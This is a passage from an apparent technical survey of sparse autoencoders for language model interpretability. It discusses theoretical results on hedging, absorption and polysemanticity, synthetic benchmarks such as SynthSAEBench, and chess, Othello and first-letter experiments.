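He tested the condition on an SAE for the small language model GPT-2. Among 3,700 active latents, or about 14 million ordered pairs, he found no violations on text like the training data. He did find violations on code and on French and German text. On French Wikipedia, a latent for French loan words fired every time a latent for "as" or "like" did. The absence of violations on training-like text fits the theory but supports it only weakly, since most pairs of rare latents would pass anyway. The violations on other text at least show that the test can fail.

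With unlimited width, splitting has no natural stopping point. If two latents with different directions are active on one input, a single latent that points straight at that activation reconstructs it equally well with less total activity. Dorrell shows that the ideal dictionary has a separate latent for each ray of activations from the decoder bias, though activations very close to the bias need none. The loss therefore doesn't favour "dog" over "poodle", or "poodle" over one particular photograph of a poodle, as the right level of detail.

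Too few latents cause a different problem. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent, which fires at the same strength on every dog. If its direction is $v_1$, it leaves out $v_2$ on every poodle, for an expected squared error of 0.05. A quarter of the dogs are poodles, so changing the direction to $v_1 + 0.25v_2$ lowers the error to 0.0375. Mixing part of the breed's direction into the "dog" latent in this way is called hedging. With two latents, the same pair of concepts produces absorption instead. Dorrell's conditions also imply that if an optimal dictionary has a latent for "dog" and none for a breed, the "dog" latent includes part of the breed's direction.

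Dorrell's results describe an idealised problem in which each input gets the best possible code. A real SAE has to compute its code with one matrix and a simple nonlinearity. His conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so they can rule out some dictionaries but don't identify which one training will find.

### The cost of monosemanticity

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, ask how much sparsity or accuracy an SAE has to give up to be monosemantic. They borrow two terms from the theory of data compression. The rate $R$ is the expected L0, and the distortion $D$ is the expected squared error. They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, for a dictionary of $M$ latents with directions $\hat{v}_i$ and true concept directions $v_\ell$:

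$$P = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(\hat{v}_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

A latent that points exactly along one concept adds nothing to the sum, and one that points halfway between two perpendicular concepts adds 0.5. For decoder directions, the faithful pair has $P = 0$ and the absorbing pair has $P = 0.25$.

Their first theorem concerns $R^*(D_0, P_0)$, the lowest rate of any SAE with distortion at most $D_0$ and polysemanticity at most $P_0$. Tightening the limit on $P$ can never reduce this rate or the lowest distortion achievable at a given rate. This is because a stricter limit leaves a smaller set of SAEs to choose from, and the minimum over a smaller set is never lower.

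Mencattini and colleagues use this theorem to audit benchmark metrics, but its implications for SAEs are weaker than they may seem. The proof would also work if $P$ were the average entry of the decoder bias. The theorem also allows the cost to be zero, as they acknowledge. For example, suppose two concepts occur independently, there are no biases, and two latents must reconstruct every input exactly. Each concept sometimes occurs alone and needs its own latent, so the faithful pair is already optimal. The paper's summary that tighter monosemanticity is "never a free lunch" therefore overstates the theorem.

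To put a size on the cost, they make several simplifying assumptions. Concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each concept is either fully present or absent. The SAE has no biases, and each latent adds a sum of whole concepts. For a monosemantic SAE with at most one latent per concept, and no latent that fires when its concept is absent, they show that

$$D + R = \text{the expected number of concepts present}$$

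In a monosemantic dictionary, each concept that is present either has an active latent, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error. In the poodle example, the expected number of concepts is 0.25. The faithful pair has a rate of 0.25 and no distortion, while a dictionary with only a "dog" latent has a rate of 0.20 and a distortion of 0.05. The absorbing pair has a rate of 0.20 and no distortion, which no monosemantic dictionary can match. Under these assumptions, perfect reconstruction with monosemantic latents requires a 25% higher rate than with the absorbing pair.

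Mencattini and colleagues call the difference a rate tax and derive a general lower bound for it. Let $\delta$ be the largest distortion among monosemantic SAEs that reconstruct at least as well as the best unrestricted SAE with rate at most $k$. Each of these monosemantic SAEs has a rate of at least the expected number of concepts minus $\delta$, which is more than $k$. That the rate exceeds $k$ adds little, because the theorem assumes that every monosemantic SAE within that limit reconstructs worse than the best unrestricted one. The main result is the size of the lower bound, which comes from the identity for $D + R$ and would change if concept directions overlapped or if strengths varied.

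They also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in 6 dimensions and an average of about 0.6 concepts per input. They varied $k$ from 1 to 8 and the weight of an added penalty on polysemanticity ($P$) from 0 to 100, with seven random seeds. Rate or distortion was higher under stricter limits on $P$. At $P = 0$ the rate-distortion curve had steps, as the identity predicts, because the only choice in a monosemantic dictionary is which concepts to leave out.

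Twenty directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the sweep goes beyond the theory's assumptions. However, the order of the curves is weak evidence, because the SAEs that meet a strict limit are a subset of those that meet a looser one, and the best of the subset could not have performed better. The size of the gaps is more informative, as is a smaller experiment with four concepts and three latents. In that experiment, the SAE started out nearly monosemantic, but during training its directions rotated away from the concepts, and its error fell below what any monosemantic dictionary could reach at the same rate.

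### Three concepts and two latents

The smallest case for which Mencattini and colleagues work out the trade-off exactly has three concepts, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and two latents that may both be active. A monosemantic dictionary must leave out one concept. The alternative dictionary has a pure latent for $k$ and a joint latent that fires when $i$ and $j$ are both present and adds both of their directions. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

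| Concepts present | Probability | Error with pure $j$ and pure $k$ | Error with joint $ij$ and pure $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| $i$ only | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| $j$ only | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| $k$ only | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| $i$ and $j$ | 0.08 | 1 | 0 |
| $i$ and $k$ | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| $j$ and $k$ | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| **Expected error** | | **0.12** | **0.08** |

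Concept $i$ is the rarest, so leaving it out is the best monosemantic choice. The joint latent still gives a lower error, and the rate falls too, from 0.27 to 0.22. Only four rows differ between the two dictionaries, and comparing them gives the general condition. The joint latent wins when

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that exactly those concepts are present. Here 0.09 is greater than 0.05. The left side is the probability of $j$ with $i$, and the right side is the probability of $j$ without $i$. In other words, the joint latent wins when $i$ accompanies $j$ more than half the time.

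Tighter sparsity makes mixing more advantageous. If only one latent may be active, the condition loosens to $p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j$, because the monosemantic dictionary now also has to drop one of $j$ and $k$ when they occur together, so it no longer has an advantage there.

Mencattini and colleagues also consider a joint latent for $i$ and $j$ paired with a latent that adds $j$ only when $i$ is absent. They call this splitting, but it has the same form as the absorbing pair for dogs and poodles. In their example, this pair beats the two pure latents when $p_{ij} > p_k + p_{ik} + p_jk$, because the dictionary drops $k$ to make room. They conclude that this kind of splitting can occur in narrow dictionaries as well as wide ones.

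### Joint occurrence or correlation?

Mencattini and colleagues argue from these inequalities that joint occurrence drives mixing and that correlation is at best a proxy for it. This is right in their toy model. Suppose $i$ and $j$ occur independently, each on 60% of inputs, and $k$ is more common. The correlation between $i$ and $j$ is zero, but $i$ occurs on 60% of the inputs that contain $j$, so the objective favors the joint latent. Now suppose $j$ occurs on 10% of inputs and $i$ on 4%, always together with $j$. The correlation is about 0.61, but $i$ occurs on only 40% of the inputs that contain $j$, so the objective favors the pure latent.

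The first of these cases arises only when concepts are present most of the time, but SAEs are meant for sparse concepts. If $i$ occurs on less than half of all inputs, it can occur on more than half of the inputs that contain $j$ only if the two are positively correlated. So for sparse concepts and two active latents, positive correlation is necessary for this kind of mixing, even if it is not sufficient.

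The claim also depends on two of the simplifications, that latents add only whole concepts and that there are no biases. Suppose instead that the latent for $j$ may add any amount $a$ of $v_i$, and that the decoder bias may supply a constant amount. If the latent still fires exactly when $j$ is present, the choice of $a$ is an ordinary regression problem, and the best value is

$$a = P(i \mid j) - P(i \mid \text{not } j)$$

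This is zero when the concepts are uncorrelated, positive when they tend to occur together and negative when they tend not to. With the probabilities in the table, it is about 0.61, leaving aside the latent for $k$. For the two independent concepts it is 0, because the bias already accounts for how common $i$ is. Real SAEs usually have a decoder bias and adjustable weights, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso's older account of hedging in terms of correlation probably describes them better.

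### What the trade-off leaves out

The measure $P$ captures only monosemanticity. It would be zero for a dictionary with fifty identical "dog" latents, and Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly monosemantic SAE could be highly redundant. $P$ also depends only on directions, so a latent that points exactly along "dog" but fires on only a tenth of dogs adds nothing to it. In the absorbing pair, the decoder version of $P$ counts the mixed direction of latent 2 but not latent 1's failure to fire on some poodles.

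When a dictionary has spare latents, rate, distortion and $P$ do not penalize splitting one concept across several of them. Suppose two latents both point along "dog" and each fires on a different half of the dogs. Rate, distortion and $P$ are the same as with a single latent that fires on every dog, but the best recall drops to 0.5.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires changing the training data, not the architecture or the optimiser. This conclusion follows only for SAEs that are already as good as their design allows, and training may stop well short of that. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a simple example with two concepts, two latents and $k = 1$. If latent 1 responds more strongly than latent 2 to both concepts,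 latent 2 never fires. Latent 1 then minimises the error by adding a weighted average of the two concept directions to the reconstruction. If the concepts are perpendicular and equally common, and latent 1 responds equally to both, the squared error is 0.5 on each. A perfect solution with one latent per concept exists, but small changes to the weights do not lead to it.

In this example, optimisation produces the polysemantic latent, since the concepts almost never occur together. Tang and colleagues call this outcome "feature absorption", by which they mean polysemanticity, not absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense. They offer the example to explain why resetting inactive latents during training helps.

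### When an SAE recovers the true concepts

The clearest positive results concern concepts so rare that two hardly ever occur on the same input. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that concepts occur independently and that their directions are at least 90 degrees apart. Their SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same matrix, transposed, for encoding and decoding. They prove that, if the dictionary is wide enough, having one latent per concept minimises the loss as concepts become extremely rare. When only one concept is present, its latent returns the right value, and every other latent receives zero or a negative number, for which ReLU outputs zero.

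If the width exactly equals the number of concepts, this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents, so both criteria hold. For wider dictionaries, Cui and colleagues prove only that it is one of the best solutions. Replacing a latent with two copies, each with its weights divided by $\sqrt{2}$, gives another, because each copy supplies half of the reconstruction and the loss stays the same. The dictionary is still monosemantic, but the concept now has two latents. Since nobody knows the number of concepts in a language model, the theorem does not guarantee concept identifiability there.

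The theorem's conditions are also narrow. They exclude the main failures by assumption, because independent concepts cannot form a hierarchy and concepts that never occur together cannot be absorbed or hedged. The ReLU result also requires all concept directions to be at least 90 degrees apart, which limits it to at most $2d$ concepts in $d$ dimensions. Cui and colleagues' synthetic test puts 200 concepts in 20 dimensions, where the limit would be 40. They note that TopK and similar activations can tolerate some directions that are closer together.

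When overlapping concepts occur together, the activation may not contain enough information to recover them. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If their values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the second and third nearly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second concept, which is actually the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third disappears. A better encoder would not help, because both sets of values produce the same activation. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the general point that an SAE can have the correct dictionary and reconstruct every activation perfectly, yet get the values of the concepts wrong.

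Cui and colleagues also give a formula for the best SAE at any level of sparsity, but it cannot be exactly right for one of the arrangements they include, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart. When two of those concepts are fully present, the SAE given by the formula reconstructs an activation of only half the correct length, so slightly larger weights would reduce the average error. The cancellation example doesn't depend on this formula. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (2025), presented extreme sparsity, a sparse activation function and sufficient width as necessary and sufficient conditions for recovery. It supported necessity with individual counterexamples, while the later version focuses more on how often recovery fails.

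Tang and colleagues drop the requirement that the encoder and decoder share a matrix. They prove that, when concepts are extremely rare, an SAE is close to optimal if and only if it correctly reconstructs each concept when that concept occurs alone. This condition is weaker than having one latent per concept. For example, the latents dog + 2 × bread and dog + bread reconstruct both concepts perfectly if their decoder directions are $v_{\text{bread}} - v_{\text{dog}}$ and $2v_{\text{dog}} - v_{\text{bread}}$. This dictionary meets the condition but fails both monosemanticity and concept identifiability. An explicit limit of one active latent would rule it out, but the reconstruction loss alone does not.

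A theorem about the optimum also does not show that training reaches it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that existing SAE training algorithms often lack rigorous guarantees.

### Guarantees for related methods

Two further results give stronger guarantees by changing the task. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies networks that learn to classify labelled data generated from hidden variables, which represent concepts. When the network has at least as many units as the classification task has relevant dimensions, the part of its representation that affects the output is a linear function of those variables, though each unit may still mix several of them.

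To get one variable per unit, Zhou and Klindt also require that the number of units equal the number of variables, that activations be non-negative with a fixed overall variance, and that the network have the least activity among the best classifiers. The variables are exponentially distributed, so small values are common and large ones are rare. Under these conditions, mixing variables in a unit increases its activity. For example, a unit that follows one exponential variable with a standard deviation of 1 has a mean of 1 and an average squared activity of 2. A unit that mixes two independent exponential variables equally, with the same overall standard deviation, has a mean of $\sqrt{2}$ and an average squared activity of 3.

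This theorem guarantees both criteria, since each unit represents one variable and each variable has one unit. But it applies to the original network's units, and only when there are enough of them for each variable to have its own. SAEs are meant for superposition, where there are fewer units than variables.

Zhou and Klindt's other result covers networks that represent more hidden variables than they have dimensions. It requires that at most $k$ variables are active at once and that every set of $2k$ variable directions is linearly independent. Two different combinations of $k$ variables then can't produce the same activation, because at most $2k$ directions would have to cancel out, which independence rules out. If three directions are spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, any two are independent but all three are not, so the guarantee holds for one active variable but not for two.

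Under these conditions, each activation has only one sufficiently sparse explanation, given the correct directions. The theorem does not show that an SAE finds those directions, or that its encoder can compute the explanation. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE's simple encoder is insufficient for accurate sparse inference, even when a solution exists. More elaborate methods use sparse optimisation to search for the best code for each input. According to Shi and colleagues, in theoretical models, recovering every combination of active concepts with a single linear map takes a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of active concepts, while sparse optimisation needs a roughly linear number.

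The remaining approach changes the training data. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train on differences between the activations of two texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase involves five concepts, but only three of them change, and the method does not need labels identifying which three.

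Without a sparsity constraint, the learned representation matches the changing concepts only up to a linear map, so each unit may mix several of them. With the constraint, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that each unit matches one changing concept, up to order and scale. This requires the constraint to equal the true average number of changes and the representation to have exactly as many units as there are changing concepts. Those concepts must have linearly independent directions, so there can be no more of them than dimensions. The pairs must be varied enough that no two concepts always change together, and the size of each change must vary continuously. The proof works because, under these conditions, any mixing of the concepts increases the average number of active units.

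Within those limits the theorem guarantees both criteria, even when concepts depend on one another. For hierarchies, the condition on continuous changes is essential. In the dog and poodle inputs, each concept is either present or absent. For differences between randomly drawn pairs of these inputs, a faithful pair of units averages 0.415 active units and an absorbing pair averages 0.35, both with perfect reconstruction. The absorbing pair therefore also satisfies the sparsity constraint, and the guarantee no longer holds. If the strengths of "dog" and "poodle" varied independently, a single unit could not represent both, and the absorbing pair would lose its sparsity advantage.

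## Experiments where the true concepts are known

Theoretical results describe the dictionary with the lowest loss, but training may never reach it. To find out what training does reach, researchers build artificial activations from known concepts. They give each concept a direction, randomly draw which concepts are present on each input and how strongly, and add up the directions, weighted by strength. The SAE receives only these sums. Because the researchers know the true concepts, they can compare every latent with every concept and calculate each latent's exact precision and recall.

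### Too few latents

To study hedging, Chanin and colleagues used just two concepts, $f_1$ and $f_2$, with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. At first they allowed the SAE a single latent. When the concepts occurred independently, the latent learned $f_1$ cleanly, and the decoder bias picked up $f_2$ at a strength of 0.2, the share of inputs on which $f_2$ occurs. The other cases turned out differently:

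| Relation between the concepts | Chance of $f_2$ with $f_1$ / without $f_1$ | One latent learns | Two latents learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 20% / 0% | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ | an absorbing pair |
| Positive correlation | 20% / 10% | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ under a weak L1 penalty, $f_1$ alone under a strong one | both concepts |
| Negative correlation | 10% / 20% | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ | both concepts |

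In the hierarchy, the latent's cosine with $f_2$ was about a quarter of its cosine with $f_1$, a little higher than the ratio of 0.2 predicted by the regression formula for hedging. The ratio is higher because the encoder also mixes in $f_2$, so the latent fires more strongly when both concepts are present, and those inputs count more in the fit. If the encoder and decoder share the same direction, the best ratio is 0.24.

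A stronger L1 penalty helps only when the features are positively correlated. In that case, a latent that responds to $f_2$ also fires on inputs with $f_2$ alone, and those extra firings increase the penalty. In a hierarchy, $f_2$ never occurs alone, so responding to it adds no extra firings. A negative part in the encoder doesn't add any either.

A second latent cures the mixing when the concepts are merely correlated, but in a hierarchy it brings absorption instead.

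Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google whose true concepts are unknown. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside a copy without the additions. If the old latents had contained parts of concepts that lacked a latent, training should move those parts into the new latents. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions. The effect was largest at widths of 4,096 and below, and shrank as dictionaries widened, but was still above zero at 65,536. When they added a single latent in one case, it came to fire on stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along its direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets. This change is consistent with hedging between a general and a more specific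 concept, but the evidence is indirect.

### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix concepts if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data from five known concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input contained two on average. One of the five was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five concepts. They started another SAE at the correct dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for the other four concepts each took on part of the concept correlated with them, with the same sign as the correlation. Without correlation, the latents did not mix concepts.

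They also proved that, with two latents of which only one may fire, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. The proof assumes that the two concepts sometimes occur together, but not that they are correlated. This seems to conflict with the uncorrelated case in the experiment, probably because the proof covers SAEs without biases, while the trained SAEs had biases and a much milder limit on firing. The experiment therefore supports the view that correlation drives mixing in realistic SAEs, rather than the joint occurrence that Mencattini and colleagues emphasize.

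A larger test had 50 correlated concepts in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 present at once.

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes concepts |
| 11 (the true value) | Each latent matches one concept |
| 18 | Some latents mix concepts, but many are correct |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity. At any L0 below the true one, this method would lead them to prefer a polysemantic dictionary to the correct one.

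Setting L0 too high also seems safer than setting it too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE still learned the right concepts, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

The right L0 also depends on width. With only 25 latents for the same 50 concepts, the latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent concepts present in an input. Some hedging remained even at that L0 because the other 25 concepts had no latents. In JumpReLU SAEs, where each latent learns its own firing threshold, L0 settled close to the true value over a wide range of sparsity penalties without being set directly.

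The true L0 is unknown for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions as a proxy. Latents that share mixed-in concepts point in similar directions, so the average should be lowest when there is least mixing. In the 50-concept test, it was lowest at an L0 of 11. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and *k*-sparse probes also performed best near that point. Published SAEs for large models often have an L0 under 100, so they conclude that most are too sparse. The proxy is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the best one, since the average was almost constant over a wide range of L0 for one Gemma layer.

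### A larger benchmark

Each of these experiments uses a handful of concepts and isolates one cause. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in 2026, combines the causes at a larger scale, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. The concepts' directions overlap slightly, with an average cosine of about 0.15 between each direction and its nearest neighbour. Concept frequencies follow a power law, so a few concepts are common and most are rare. An input contains 34 concepts on average.

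Of these concepts, 10,880 belong to 128 hierarchies. Each has a root concept with four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can be present only with its parent, and two children of the same parent never occur together. The concepts also have weak random correlations. A child's strength scales with its parent's, so the two keep a roughly fixed ratio, which especially favors absorption.

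The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of concepts, on the grounds that real SAEs are also narrower than the models they describe. Three scores measure how well they recover the concepts. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), shares its name with the correlation between activations in the earlier discussion of measures, but here it compares directions. For $M$ latents with unit decoder directions $w_j$ and $N$ concepts with unit directions $d_i$,

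$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(M,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

where the matching pairs latents and concepts one to one so as to make the total as large as possible. The second score, uniqueness, assigns each latent to the concept whose direction is closest and divides the number of different concepts chosen by $M$. The third is F1. It treats each latent as a detector for that closest concept, counts any activation above zero as a firing, and averages over latents.

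F1 alone would not detect redundancy. If a dictionary contained two copies of each of 2,048 correct latents, its F1 could be perfect, while its uniqueness would be 0.5 and its MCC about 0.57. F1 also does not account for concepts that are not matched to any latent.

Absorption lowers two of the scores. In the dog and poodle example, the faithful pair scores 1 on everything. The absorbing pair has an MCC of 0.85, because its second latent points halfway between the two concepts. Its average F1 is 0.93 if the benchmark assigns that latent to "poodle", but only 0.63 if it chooses "dog", which is equally close, because the latent fires on only a quarter of the dogs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reuses the benchmark but assigns each latent to the concept whose presence best correlates with the latent's firing. Under that rule, the second latent is assigned to "poodle"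 with no tie.

### Reconstruction and latent quality come apart

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs (standard L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each. In a Matryoshka SAE, nested groups of latents of several sizes, all starting from the first latent, must each reconstruct the input on their own. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time, choosing the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained.

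Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but scored poorly on both MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly, with results between these two. Matryoshka SAEs did much worse at low L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to latents that almost never fired.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the 16,384 concepts. With fewer dimensions, concept directions overlap more, and most designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better, though their MCC and F1 fell. Their flexible encoder apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error without finding the concepts. Stronger correlation between concepts had a similar but milder effect. Most designs reconstructed the activations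 better, and F1 fell slightly.

The best design, Matryoshka, peaked at an F1 of about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic regression probes with labels on the same activations, and these averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts, so the activations contain the information that the latents miss. The comparison favours the probes, though, because each probe had a threshold tuned for its concept, while all the latents used a threshold of zero.

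L0 is the main control over the kind of error latents make. As it rises, recall improves and precision falls. In a very sparse SAE, only a few latents can be active at once, so a latent misses cases where its concept is weak. When more can be active, latents also fire on faint overlaps with other concepts. Changing L0 therefore partly trades concept identifiability against monosemanticity.

High precision at low L0 is compatible with the result in *Sparse but Wrong*, where low L0 made every latent polysemantic, because precision depends on when a latent fires and the *Sparse but Wrong* result concerns its decoder direction. For example, a "dog" latent can fire only on dogs and still have a decoder direction that includes some of the "leash" direction. Its precision would be perfect, but its MCC would be lower, and steering a model with it would add leashes as well as dogs.

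Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested what happens when a concept's strength varies more. For every SAE design, MCC rose because strong occurrences made the concepts' directions easier to find, and F1 fell because weak occurrences became hard to tell from overlap noise. Standard L1 SAEs, which did poorly elsewhere, had the highest MCC under these conditions.

### A conflicting ranking

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also planted concepts but found a different ranking. Their main test has 3,200 independent concepts in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present per input. The SAEs also have 3,200 latents, with a target L0 of 20. They count a concept as recovered if its cosine with the nearest decoder direction exceeds 0.8.

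When all concepts were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered three of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, even though these three designs explained about 67% of the variance. When frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent concepts.

TopK's success is surprising because the number of concepts varies from input to input, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK's flexible limit should therefore fit the data better than TopK's fixed limit of 20. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the rigid limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. The result is evidence against the expectation in *Sparse but Wrong* that findings for BatchTopK would carry over to TopK because the designs are so similar.

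The data alone cannot explain the disagreement about Matryoshka SAEs, because Korznikov and colleagues found much the same order on SynthSAEBench:

| Design | Variance explained, $k=20$ | MMCS, $k=20$ | Variance explained, $k=100$ | MMCS, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
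| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka comes last in this table, which conflicts with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, where it came first. TopK's lead does not, since they did not test TopK. The designs also rank almost the same by reconstruction as by recovery in this table, whereas the two rankings diverged in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs.

One difference is that MMCS, the mean maximum cosine similarity, matches each concept to its closest latent and lets several concepts share a latent. At the benchmark's recommended width, this could favor latents that mix concepts. A dictionary of 4,096 latents that had learned 4,096 concepts perfectly would have an MCC of 1. But if MMCS averages over all 16,384 concepts, the dictionary's MMCS would be about 0.35, because the other 12,288 concepts would contribute only their chance overlap with some latent. A dictionary in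 which every latent pointed midway between four concepts would have an MMCS of about 0.5.

No dictionary of that width could reach TopK's 0.825 under this version of the score. Either Korznikov and colleagues averaged over latents instead of concepts, or they used a much wider dictionary. A wider dictionary seems more likely, because they kept the hyperparameters of their own test, in which the width equalled the number of concepts. That would also make hedging much less likely in their SAEs than in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's.

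The experiments also differ in sparsity and training. An input contains 34 concepts on average, so a $k$ of 20 is well below the true number and a $k$ of 100 is far above it. All four designs did better at 100, which fits the finding that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed the auxiliary loss for Matryoshka SAEs so that inactive latents in each nested part learned from that part's own error. This improved the results, especially at low L0.

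Neither study varies these choices one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. For now, the synthetic evidence supports only the claim that Matryoshka SAEs recover concepts best in narrow dictionaries, at moderate L0 and with the modified loss. TopK's advantage is also in doubt. Korznikov and colleagues call it an artifact of the simplified setting, because on real activations TopK SAEs, like the other designs, did little better than versions with parts frozen at random values.

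### The assumptions behind planted concepts

All of these data sets assume that each concept is a single direction, but some concepts in language models are not. For example, there is evidence of concepts whose values lie on a circle. Their settings are also partly guesswork, since nobody knows how many concepts a language model has, or how strongly they overlap and depend on one another.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend SynthSAEBench as a minimum test, arguing that a design that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work when they do not. This is a reasonable use of the benchmark, but passing would not show that a design works on a real model. A failure is also weaker evidence against a design if the artificial data are harder than real activations in some other respect. This may be true of Korznikov and colleagues' main test, which has 20 active concepts in 100 dimensions,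 compared with 34 in 768 for SynthSAEBench.

Planted concepts may also differ from the ones that people name. Chanin gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might represent as separate directions for the capital and the lowercase letter. An SAE that recovered both directions perfectly would get the highest score, but anyone looking for the letter L would still find it split in two.

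These experiments provide a good deal of evidence about mixing and absorption, but little about how much a concept splits across latents when the dictionary has more latents than there are concepts. The hedging and L0 experiments, the standard SynthSAEBench runs, and Korznikov and colleagues' main test never use a dictionary that large.

### Chess and Othello

In an earlier study, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used language models that had learned to predict moves from transcripts of chess and Othello games. The transcripts list only the moves, but the rules determine the board after each one, so every position can be labeled exactly. Previous work had shown that linear probes can read the board from these models' activations. The models therefore represent the board in some form, which they learned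 without researchers planting any directions.

The concepts were properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), and Othello has 128 (two colours of disc on 64 squares). For chess, Karvonen and colleagues added strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

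Coverage is the average, over properties, of the best F1 score that any single latent achieves for each property. A latent counts as firing when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and Karvonen and colleagues tried fractions from 0 to 0.9. Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find every latent that predicts some property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, it marks a property as present whenever any of the latents found for it fires, and computes the F1 score of the resulting board.

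In the dog example, dictionary A's latent for dogs and bread has an F1 of 0.67 for "dog", which gives partial coverage, but it contributes nothing to reconstruction because its precision is 0.5. Dictionary B, with one latent for poodles and one for other dogs, has a coverage of 0.89 for "dog" and a perfect reconstruction score, because either latent is enough. Both mixing and splitting therefore lower coverage, while no amount of splitting lowers reconstruction as long as the pieces are precise.

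Some latents also count toward reconstruction even though they fail a strict test of monosemanticity. A latent that fires only on one common arrangement of king, rook and pawns predicts the position of every piece in it with high precision, so it counts as a good detector for several properties. Whether it represents one concept or several depends on the researchers' list of properties, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to which properties they chose.

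## Experiments with labelled concepts in language and vision models

Some properties of ordinary text and photographs are easy to label, such as a word's first letter or the colour of a bird's wings, even though the data lack the complete labels available for chess positions. Researchers can check how an SAE's latents represent these concepts without knowing what else the model represents.

### First letters

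Chanin and colleagues used first letters as the concepts in their study of absorption. A short program can label any word correctly, and the language model Gemma-2-2B is good at identifying first letters. They prompted the model with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by the same line for a new word with the answer missing. They recorded the activations at the new word, which was always a single token.

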